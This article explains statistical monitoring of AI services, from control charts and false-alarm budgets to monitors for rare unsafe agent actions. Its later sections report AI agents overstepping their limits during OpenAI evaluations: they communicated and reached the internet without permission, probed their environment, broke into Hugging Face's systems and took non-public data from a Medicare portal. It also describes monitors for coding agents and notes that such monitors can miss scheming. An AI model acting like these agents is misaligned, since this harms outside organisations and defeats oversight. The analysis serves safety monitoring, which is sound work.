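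Releases are harder to handle, because a new model can change a metric without being worse. The team can reasonably set a new baseline for each version once people have checked a sample of its work. Until then, the best comparison is the old version on the same days. If the team gives the new version to a random 5 per cent of users and leaves the rest on the old one, the day of the week, holidays and growth affect both groups alike.

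Growth makes raw counts rise, so the team should chart rates. New users can also change the mix of cases. One common response is a rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous seven days, which adapts to slow changes, including slow decline. A failure rate that rises by 0.01 percentage points a day will double from 2 to 4 per cent in 200 days, yet each day will be only about 0.04 points above the average of the week before. A second chart with a fixed baseline is therefore worth keeping.

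Statistical adjustment involves the same trade-off. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* adjusts hospitals' results for case mix, then for the year and quarter, which stand in for long-term trends and seasons. Adjusting for the season prevents false alarms every winter, but adjusting for the year can hide a real deterioration that affects all the hospitals together.

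### The control chart for a proportion

A control chart plots a metric over time with a line at its normal level and a limit on either side. Walter Shewhart introduced the method in 1924 for manufacturing. For a proportion, such as the share of requests that fail, the limits are:

*p̄* ± 3√[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*]

Here *p̄* is the average proportion in the baseline and *n* is the number of requests that day. The square root is the standard deviation expected from chance alone, often written as sigma, so these are called three-sigma limits. If 2 per cent of requests normally fail and the service handles 10,000 a day, sigma is 0.14 percentage points and the limits are 1.58 and 2.42 per cent.

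The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. On a large service, this assumption makes the limits much too narrow. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* illustrates this with 20 weeks of data from English emergency departments, which saw about 95 per cent of patients within four hours. With around 280,000 patients a week, the limits are only 0.12 percentage points on either side of the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Those weeks need not have been unusual, because waiting times depend on weather, staffing and many other factors that the formula does not include.

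A correction by David Laney multiplies sigma by a factor estimated from the data. To estimate the factor, the analyst expresses each week's result as a number of sigmas from the average, takes the absolute difference between each week and the next, and divides the average difference by 1.128. In the emergency data the factor is between 10 and 11, and the wider limits contain all 20 weeks. An AI service with millions of requests a day will probably need the same correction. When there is no extra variation, the factor is close to 1, so the correction does little harm.

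### Catching smaller changes

The Shewhart chart judges each day separately, so it's good at catching a large jump and bad at catching a small shift that persists. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines each new value with the past:

*Z*ₜ = *λY*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*Z*ₜ₋₁

*Y*ₜ is today's value and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on today. With *λ* = 0.25, today counts for a quarter of the average, yesterday for 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 per cent, and earlier days for progressively less. Averaging cancels out much of the random variation, so the limits can be tighter. The limits are the baseline ± *Lσ*√[*λ*/(2 − *λ*)], where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single day's value and *L* is the multiplier, which is 3 in the Shewhart chart. With *λ* = 0.25 and *L* = 3, the limits are 1.13*σ* from the baseline.

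Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how long each chart takes on average to signal a change. They set every chart to give one false alarm per 500 observations, so that the comparison would be fair:

| Size of the shift | Shewhart chart | EWMA, *λ* = 0.25 | EWMA, *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 sigma | 201 observations | 47.7 | 28.0 |
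| 1 sigma | 54.6 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| 2 sigma | 7.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 sigma | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4 sigma | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

With one observation a day, the Shewhart chart would take nearly eight weeks to detect a one-sigma shift, while the EWMA would take about eleven days. The Shewhart chart is faster at detecting a four-sigma jump. Running both charts on an important metric covers both cases but adds some false alarms.

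The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence that the metric has moved from one specified level to another. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the version for yes-or-no outcomes. If *θ*₀ is the healthy failure rate and *θ*₁ is the rate the team wants to catch, the score after each request is:

*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

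where *W*ₜ is log(*θ*₁/*θ*₀) if the request fails and log[(1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀)] if it succeeds. To catch a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, each failure adds 0.69 and each success subtracts 0.02. A hundred requests with two failures move the score down by about 0.6, and a hundred with four failures move it up by about 0.8. The score can't fall below zero, so a long healthy spell doesn't build up credit that would delay the alarm. An alarm sounds when the score passes a limit that the team chose by weighing how often it will accept a false alarm against how long it can wait for a true one.

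The CUSUM is a sequential test, so it allows for repeated checks, which an ordinary significance test does not. If a team compares two versions with an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level and looks once, it has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If it looks ten times at evenly spaced points as the data build up, and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 19 per cent. A dashboard that recalculates an ordinary significance test every morning raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

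The EWMA and CUSUM detect a change about equally fast, as Lucas and Saccucci found, so the choice between them may depend on which is easier to read. Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared how the charts track a proportion in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*. They simulated a urology practice in Michigan in which the share of patients who got an unnecessary bone scan rose from 5.9 to 11.4 per cent, and they set every chart to a 10 per cent chance of a false signal over five years. The ordinary proportion chart took 23 quarters on average to signal the rise, the two CUSUM charts took 6.7 and 7.2, and the EWMA took 5.5. Inadomi and colleagues judged the proportion chart easiest to read and the CUSUM charts hardest, because a CUSUM score isn't a rate that a doctor would recognise.

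The simulated practice had only 26 such patients per quarter, so nearly doubling the rate shifted it by just 1.2 sigma. With 10,000 requests a day, the same rise would be about 23 sigma by the simple formula, and every chart would signal it on the first day. The choice of chart therefore matters most for small changes and small slices.

### A budget for false alarms

*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) calculates that a point on a stable metric with normally distributed values falls outside three-sigma limits with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 points. One daily chart will therefore produce about one false alarm a year, and 200 daily charts will produce 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 a day, or about one every two days. If the team splits each of the 200 metrics into 20 slices, it will have 4,000 charts and about 11 false alarms a day, and people will soon stop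 reading the alarms.

Extra rules make this worse. For example, many charting guides also recommend an alarm after eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line. *Looking for Signals on SPC charts* notes that a traditional set of such rules works best on charts with 20 to 30 points (up to about a month of daily data) and gives more false positives on longer ones.

A team does better to start with the number of false alarms its staff can investigate. If a team with 200 charts will accept one false alarm a month, each chart can give one every 6,000 days, which requires limits of about 3.8 sigma. These wider limits miss more real changes. A three-sigma jump has a 50 per cent chance of crossing a three-sigma limit on the first day, but only about a 21 per cent chance of crossing a 3.8-sigma limit. The team can reduce this loss of sensitivity by choosing perhaps ten metrics whose alarms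 may wake someone at night and reviewing the other 190 weekly.

These figures are averages, and false alarms tend to cluster. Tool failures, retries and response times often rise together, so one unlucky day can set off alarms on five charts. Five alarms from related metrics are much weaker evidence of a real problem than five from independent ones.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the fullest account. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so a fault can affect only one combination of chip and platform.

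| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Short requests went to servers set up for a coming one-million-token context window | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September; rollout complete by 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration of TPU servers produced Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
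| Faulty choice of words | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 possible; from 25 or 26 August | Rolled back on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, on Opus 3 on 12 September, and also on Sonnet 4 |

The misrouting initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The share never exceeded 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI.

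Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. One user could have problems all afternoon while a colleague noticed none, so conflicting reports about the service could both be accurate.

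The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for TPU software that occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

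Anthropic had the usual safeguards. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and new code went to small groups first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these didn't isolate the faults:

- The evaluations were noisy and didn't capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Early complaints looked like the normal variation in user feedback.
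- Each fault had different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to any one cause.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback.
- Staff had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change.

The timing would also have spoiled a baseline, because a team that treated the three weeks before 29 August as healthy would have included misrouted requests on every day. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the misrouting as resolved and dated it from 5 August to 4 September, but the postmortem shows that the fix was still rolling out until 16 September or later. An analyst who used the incident page to pick a clean period could have started it up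 to two weeks too early.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and began work on tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

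These changes are sensible, but the postmortem gives no before-and-after figures, so outsiders can't judge how much they help. A simpler metric, the share of short requests sent to the long-context servers, might have revealed the misrouting earliest. That share should be near zero when routing works, so even 0.8 per cent would have stood out without any measurement of quality. But someone would have had to anticipate that failure and log which server pool handled each request.

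### How many requests it takes to notice

The size of the misrouting helps explain why an overall average was so poor at detecting it. Suppose an error marker, such as a syntax error in generated code, appears in 2 per cent of healthy responses and 4 per cent of degraded ones (these rates are hypothetical, not Anthropic's). If 0.8 per cent of responses are degraded, the overall rate rises only from 2 to 2.016 per cent.

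The number of requests needed in each of two groups, one healthy and one possibly affected, is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the marker's rates in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5 per cent significance level (the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed) and 80 per cent power (the chance of detecting a real difference of this size).

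| Comparison | Marker rates | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 2% and 2.016% | About 12 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 2% and 2.32% | About 32,000 |
| Requests in the affected server pool against those elsewhere | 2% and 4% | About 1,100 |

The required sample size depends on the square of the difference. If the fault is diluted among 125 times as many requests, the difference is 125 times smaller and the sample has to be roughly 10,000 times larger.

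On a service with a million requests a day, the first comparison would take 12 days of affected traffic. The third would take less than four hours, because 8,000 misrouted requests arrive each day. The third comparison has to be limited to short requests, because the long ones that belong in that pool may have a different error rate anyway.

Slicing this way works only if the slice matches the fault. Splitting the traffic by country would leave 0.8 per cent of requests degraded in every slice, with less data in each. Nobody knows beforehand which slice will matter, so a team has to watch many, and each one adds false alarms. The team can limit these by using a much stricter threshold. At the three-sigma level instead of 5 per cent, detecting the fault in the affected pool would still take only about 2,100 requests.

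The formula also assumes that each request is independent, but requests from one user resemble each other. Someone who works in an unusual programming language may see syntax errors all day, and sticky routing keeps a user on the same faulty server. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of requests per user and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one user's requests are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The three sample sizes then rise to about 24 million, 63,000 and 2,200. A few very heavy users would push them higher still.

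### Alarms that adapt

Since normal behaviour keeps changing, some researchers have tried to make the limits adjust themselves. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a method for agents that combines about 15 metrics:

1. It expresses each metric as a number of standard deviations from its recent average, typically over the last 80 readings.
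2. It combines the metrics into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost.
3. It keeps an EWMA of each score and raises an alarm when the score moves too far from it.
4. It measures how unusual the five scores are in combination, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the scores normally move together.

The fourth step can detect problems that don't show up on separate charts. If speed and safety scores usually rise and fall together, a day with slightly higher speed and slightly lower safety may be very unusual even though each score is within its own limits.

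Shukla tested the method on a simulated agent that drifts away from its goal, and averaged ten runs:

| Method | Average delay before detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| EWMA only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Combined method | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

All the gains come from simulations in which Shukla wrote both the faults and the healthy behaviour. He also describes 8,400 events from two weeks of a real office assistant's operation. Two people labelled these events with good agreement, but he gives no separate results for them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Shukla acknowledges that the simulations are simplified.

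Its numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the text, the time saved over fixed limits ranges from 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across fault types, but the table shows 6.7 seconds for goal drift. At a setting that catches 95 per cent of faults, false alarms rise to 7.5 per cent, so the 0.9 per cent rate probably comes from a setting that misses more faults. Even 0.9 per cent could be a lot in practice. If it applies to every reading and the system takes one each minute, staff would get about 13 false alarms a day.

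Shukla recommends calibrating the method on a "quiet period" of normal operation, so a team still needs to find a healthy baseline. Like every rolling average, the method will also miss a slow enough decline, because the baseline shifts along with the metric.

### The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020

Before AI agents were in use, hospitals had to decide what to do about a sudden jump in alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It compared the week starting three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week starting three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert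 rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

Part of that rise came about because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But cancellations can't explain all of it, because even if the missing patients had never set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14 per cent. The remaining patients, including those with COVID-19, must have set off more alerts than the earlier ones did.

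A control chart of the share of patients with alerts might have given an early warning. In the eight weeks before the first cases, that share varied between 8.5 and 9.6 per cent, which gives three-sigma limits of roughly 8.2 and 9.9 per cent. In the week starting seven days after the first case, it was 10.6 per cent, while the number of alerts per day was still normal. A team that charted only the number of alerts would have waited another week for a clear signal. This analysis uses hindsight and data pooled from 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's figures would vary more.

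Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital were the first to notice that a sepsis model was producing too many alerts. After they reported the problem, the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, 2021), a letter co-written by the chair of the hospital's clinical AI committee, describes the alerts as spurious. It attributes them to the pandemic changing the link between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model relied on.

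That explanation is plausible, but Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their counts can't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. The decision to pause didn't depend on this, because staff were overstretched and even correct alerts can be disruptive when nobody has time to respond. Hospitals had also designed their responses to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

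### Acting on an alarm

Michigan could act because a committee already had the authority to switch the model off. Finlayson recommends making such a committee responsible for monitoring, and making it easy for clinicians to report problems and learn what came of their reports. The committee should also hear in advance about software changes elsewhere in the hospital, because even a routine update to the patient-record system can change the meaning of a field that the model uses.

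An AI company needs a similar arrangement, with a named person for each alarm. This is one possible division, with illustrative deadlines:

| Alarm | Who acts | Deadline | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large jump in dangerous actions or in one server pool's errors | The engineer on call, who may roll back without asking | 15 minutes | Stop or reverse the latest change |
| A small shift that persists on an EWMA or CUSUM chart | The metric's owner | One working day | Check coverage and definitions, then compare slices |
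| One point just outside the limits of a minor metric | The metric's owner | The next weekly review | See whether it has happened again |
| No data | The engineer on call | One hour | Restore the logging, and treat the system's state as unknown |

The deadlines have to apply at weekends too. Anthropic's traffic change came on a Friday, and the worst hour of misrouting was on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend.

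A team should roll back to the previous version before it knows the cause of a problem if it expects waiting to do more harm than rolling back. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent after a release, on a service with 50,000 requests an hour, adding 1,000 failures an hour. If the investigation will take 12 hours and there's a 50 per cent chance that the release is to blame, rolling back now will prevent 6,000 failures on average. The team should therefore roll back first, unless doing so would cause comparable damage. If the fault could injure someone or destroy data, a much smaller chance that the release is to blame is enough to justify a rollback.

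Rolling back is sometimes more dangerous than keeping the new version. The old version may have a known security hole, or the new one may have changed stored data into a form the old one can't read. The team should check for both problems before each release. If rollback isn't safe, the team can switch off the affected feature or take a server pool out of service.

A rollback also provides evidence about the cause, but only if the team first saves the faulty version's logs and settings. If the metric recovers afterwards, that doesn't prove the release was at fault, since a metric that crossed a limit by chance will usually return to normal without a rollback. When the fault is mild, the team can roll back a random half of the servers and compare the two halves. It should roll back every server if the fault is serious, and look for the cause on a test system.

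In September 2025, Anthropic twice rolled back new word-selection code on incomplete evidence. It did so on Opus 3 because users' complaints were compatible with the compiler bug, and on Sonnet 4 even though a long investigation had failed to reproduce the bug there. Rolling back had little downside, since the older code worked and a safe replacement was only slightly less efficient.

The chart needs a reset after a rollback or a fix, because the fix may not have worked. Lucas and Saccucci suggest restarting the EWMA halfway between the baseline and the limit instead of at the baseline. In their example, the process was still faulty at the restart, and the alarm came at the third observation instead of the sixth. If the process is healthy, the effect of the different starting value fades after a few observations.

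## Counting rare unsafe actions by agents

A control chart suits failures that happen every day, because a team can learn what a normal day looks like. It is poor at detecting break-ins by an agent into another organisation's computers, because the acceptable number is zero and one case is enough to start an investigation. Suppose break-ins happen once every ten months on average. The three-sigma limit for a monthly count of rare events is the average plus three times its square root, here 0.1 + 3√0.1, or about 1.05. A month with one break-in is below that limit, so it would not trigger an alarm.

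An average hides the event even more. If one run in 10 million ends in a break-in, 99.99999 per cent of runs don't, and a dashboard will round that to 100. Comparing periods doesn't help much either. Suppose a company has one break-in in the spring and three in the summer, with equal traffic. If the risk hasn't changed, each of the four was equally likely to fall in either season, and the chance of at least three falling in the summer was 31 per cent (5 in 16). The company has no good evidence that the risk has tripled, but it would be reckless to wait for a clearer trend.

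It can still measure how much it monitors, what it finds and how fast it reacts:

| Metric | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitored runs divided by all runs | The few unmonitored runs may be the riskiest |
| Alerts by severity | Number of alerts at each level, with deliberate tests listed separately | A new monitor or a revised scale changes the numbers |
| Share confirmed on review | Alerts that reviewers judge correct, divided by alerts reviewed | It leaves out cases that raised no alert |
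| Time to detection | From the unsafe action until someone recognises it | It leaves out cases that nobody has found yet |
| Time to notification | From recognition until the affected organisation knows | A message can sit unread |

The counts also need a stated unit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A monthly chart would show the intrusion as one incident, but could show thousands if it counted unsafe actions. Incidents are usually the better unit for a headline count because one agent can repeat the same action many times.

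### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reads each run, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls. More serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitoring covered 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

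SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had by then been running for five months and had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those conversations came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

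Coverage of 99.9 per cent still leaves 10,000 runs in every 10 million unmonitored. Engineers may also use bespoke setups to try unusual things. The figure describes coverage at the time of the announcement, so coverage may have been lower earlier in the five months.

To convert the 1,000 alerts into a rate of real misbehaviour, we need to know how many came from tests and what share of the others reviewers confirmed. If 800 came from tests and reviewers confirmed half of the others, there were 100 real cases. If 400 came from tests and reviewers confirmed 90 per cent of the others, there were 540. The tests also serve as planted faults, so the share that the monitor flagged gives a rough estimate of its sensitivity.

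An agent can do serious damage without scheming, just by trying too hard to finish a task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the July intrusion to attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations. If a scale reserves its highest level for bad motives, the count at that level could stay at zero while agents break into other companies. Rating the consequences and the apparent motive separately is safer.

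OpenAI's account of the intrusion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), doesn't update the alert counts. It says that monitoring before July covered "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, which is less precise than 99.9 per cent. More importantly, those monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the intrusion. The March figures could all be correct without indicating the risk of the July intrusion, because they covered a different set of runs.

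### What a count of zero means

A count of zero doesn't prove that the risk is zero, but it can limit how large the risk is likely to be. Let *p* be the chance that a run contains an unsafe action, *s* the monitor's sensitivity and *n* the number of runs. If the runs are independent and the monitor raises no false alarms, the chance of finding no cases is:

(1 − *ps*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one alert more than 95 per cent of the time. For small *p*, the bound is approximately:

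*p* = 3 / (*ns*)

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Statisticians call the version with perfect sensitivity the rule of three. With no cases in 10 million runs, the results are:

| Share of cases the monitor would catch | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million |
| 50% | 6 in 10 million |
| 10% | 30 in 10 million |
| Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is the usual situation for the most serious behaviour. Nobody has a collection of real scheming agents to test a monitor on, so the share it would catch is unknown. If it reports zero cases in 10 million runs, there may have been none, or the monitor may have missed them.

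Even with the result in the first row, a company that plans another 10 million runs could expect up to three more cases, which may be too many if each could lead to a break-in. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, it would need 30 million runs without a case.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. In July, OpenAI's agents shared discoveries with each other, so one agent's success made others more likely to misbehave. Suppose 10 million runs come in 1,000 batches, and agents within a batch can influence one another. If a batch tends to go wrong as a whole or not at all, a clean record counts as closer to 1,000 independent trials than to 10 million, and the bound is about 3 in 1,000 batches.

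A bound applies only to the kind of work it was calculated from. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation the agents had been attempting. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A rate measured in customer traffic could therefore be a hundred times too low for evaluations that run without those protections.

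The kind of task also made a large difference. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A team should count impossible or very hard tasks separately, because millions of clean runs on easy work give little information about what agents do when they're stuck.

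In October 2026, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the July intrusion and found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). If the search covered 300 million records and would have found every case, the upper bound on the rate of such cases would be 1 in 100 million. The actual bound depends on what share of cases the search would have found, and it applies only to Australian sites. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed by late August that their models hacked real systems during testing.

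### Testing the monitor against employees' reports

SecurityBrief New Zealand writes that, according to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels and found further incidents that they hadn't reported. This is some evidence of the monitor's sensitivity, but its strength depends on the number of reports and on whether employees tend to notice the same things as the monitor.

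Capture–recapture is a way to work this out. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. For unsafe actions, the monitor makes the first catch and employees make the second:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

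*N* is the estimated number of real cases, *n*₁ the number of confirmed alerts, *n*₂ the number of confirmed employee reports and *m* the number of cases on both lists. With 40 alerts and 10 reports, two possible overlaps give these results:

| Employee reports that the monitor also flagged | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated real cases | Estimated cases that neither found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 40 | 0 |
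| 5 of 10 | 50% | 80 | 35 |

OpenAI's claim corresponds to the first row, but a perfect score on ten reports is fairly weak evidence. A monitor that catches only 74 per cent of cases would still flag all ten about 5 per cent of the time, so the 40 alerts could represent as many as 54 cases. With only three employee reports, a monitor that catches 37 per cent of cases would flag all three about as often, and the 40 alerts could represent about 108 cases.

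The main problem is that the method assumes the two sources find cases independently, and more reports wouldn't fix this. In practice, both sources are likely to find the most visible cases. Suppose there are 100 real cases, of which 40 are obvious, such as an agent deleting a colleague's files, and 60 are quiet, such as an agent reading data it shouldn't. The monitor flags all 40 obvious cases and none of the quiet ones, and employees report 10 of the obvious ones. Because the monitor also flagged all 10 reported cases, the formula gives a total of 40 instead of 100.

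The estimate can also be too high if employees don't bother to report something the monitor has already flagged, because the overlap between the two lists will be too small. If they report something only because they heard about the alert, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Employees should therefore be able to file reports without knowing what the monitor found, and reviewers should match the two lists afterwards. Before matching them, reviewers have to remove false alerts, since each one inflates the estimate.

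A third source helps most if it can find unsafe actions that the first two miss. A random sample of runs is unlikely to contain such rare actions, but outside organisations can report how an agent's actions affected their own systems. An outside organisation was the first to recognise the July intrusion.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its internal systems. Investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

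The time to detection was therefore eight days measured to the alert, or nine measured to when OpenAI understood what had happened. The longer figure is more useful to Hugging Face, because OpenAI couldn't tell Hugging Face anything before then.

Both figures start the clock at the break-in, although agents had been misbehaving inside OpenAI for weeks. Some of the records of that behaviour reached people at the time:

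| Record | When it existed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A team's observation of agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | Late May | Its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July |
| An alert from a security tool | 27 June | Staff traced it to the agents' communication and let the evaluation continue |
| The agents' reasoning and actions | As each run took place | No chain-of-thought monitor read them during these evaluations; OpenAI analysed them after the intrusion |
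| An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | 19 July | It started the investigation |

The dates and the decision on 27 June come from Axios and OpenAI. Missing data was only part of the problem. On 27 June the alert was correct, and people reviewed it and found its source, but the evaluation continued. A chart of alerts confirmed on review would still have counted this alert as a success for the monitor. A team should therefore also record what reviewers did about each confirmed alert and how long that took.

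The agents' reasoning contained earlier warnings. A chain-of-thought monitor is a model that reads another model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI later applied such monitors to a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the intrusion. It found that forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environment had become more common as training went on. A trend chart might have worked for these smaller violations because, unlike the break-in, they happened often enough to have a measurable rate.

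OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, which would have been over a week before the alert of 19 July. Testing a monitor on the records of a known incident is sensible, but this test probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked, since OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of these kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood at the start of July and report how many false alarms it raised on ordinary runs. An early page might not have been enough, since staff had already seen a correct alert in June and carried on.

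OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A responder who is unsure must therefore stop the run, whereas in June the run continued. OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This closes the gap in coverage that mattered in July, but judging how well the new rules work will require a published record of alerts and response times.

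### The Medicare portal

The second case took much longer to find. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public statistics and internal files. In its September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said that this and similar access to other government sites happened during its internal training and evaluation.

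Nobody noticed an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health portal in June. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had also failed to detect the access. Capture–recapture fails for events this hard to detect. If OpenAI had compared its live alerts with complaints from outside organisations in July, the Medicare case would have been on neither list.

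OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August by searching old records. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The evidence had existed for almost eight weeks before anyone examined it. Keeping the logs made the discovery possible, but it did not shorten the intrusion or warn the agency at the time.

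OpenAI then took about another month to tell anyone in the Australian government. Its email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. It went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it in a daily check at 2.12 p.m. the next day, 35 and a half hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. "Time to notification" could mean the time until OpenAI sent the message, until someone read it, or until the people who could coordinate a response knew. A company directly controls only the first, but it can shorten the others by phoning a named official instead of emailing a public inbox.

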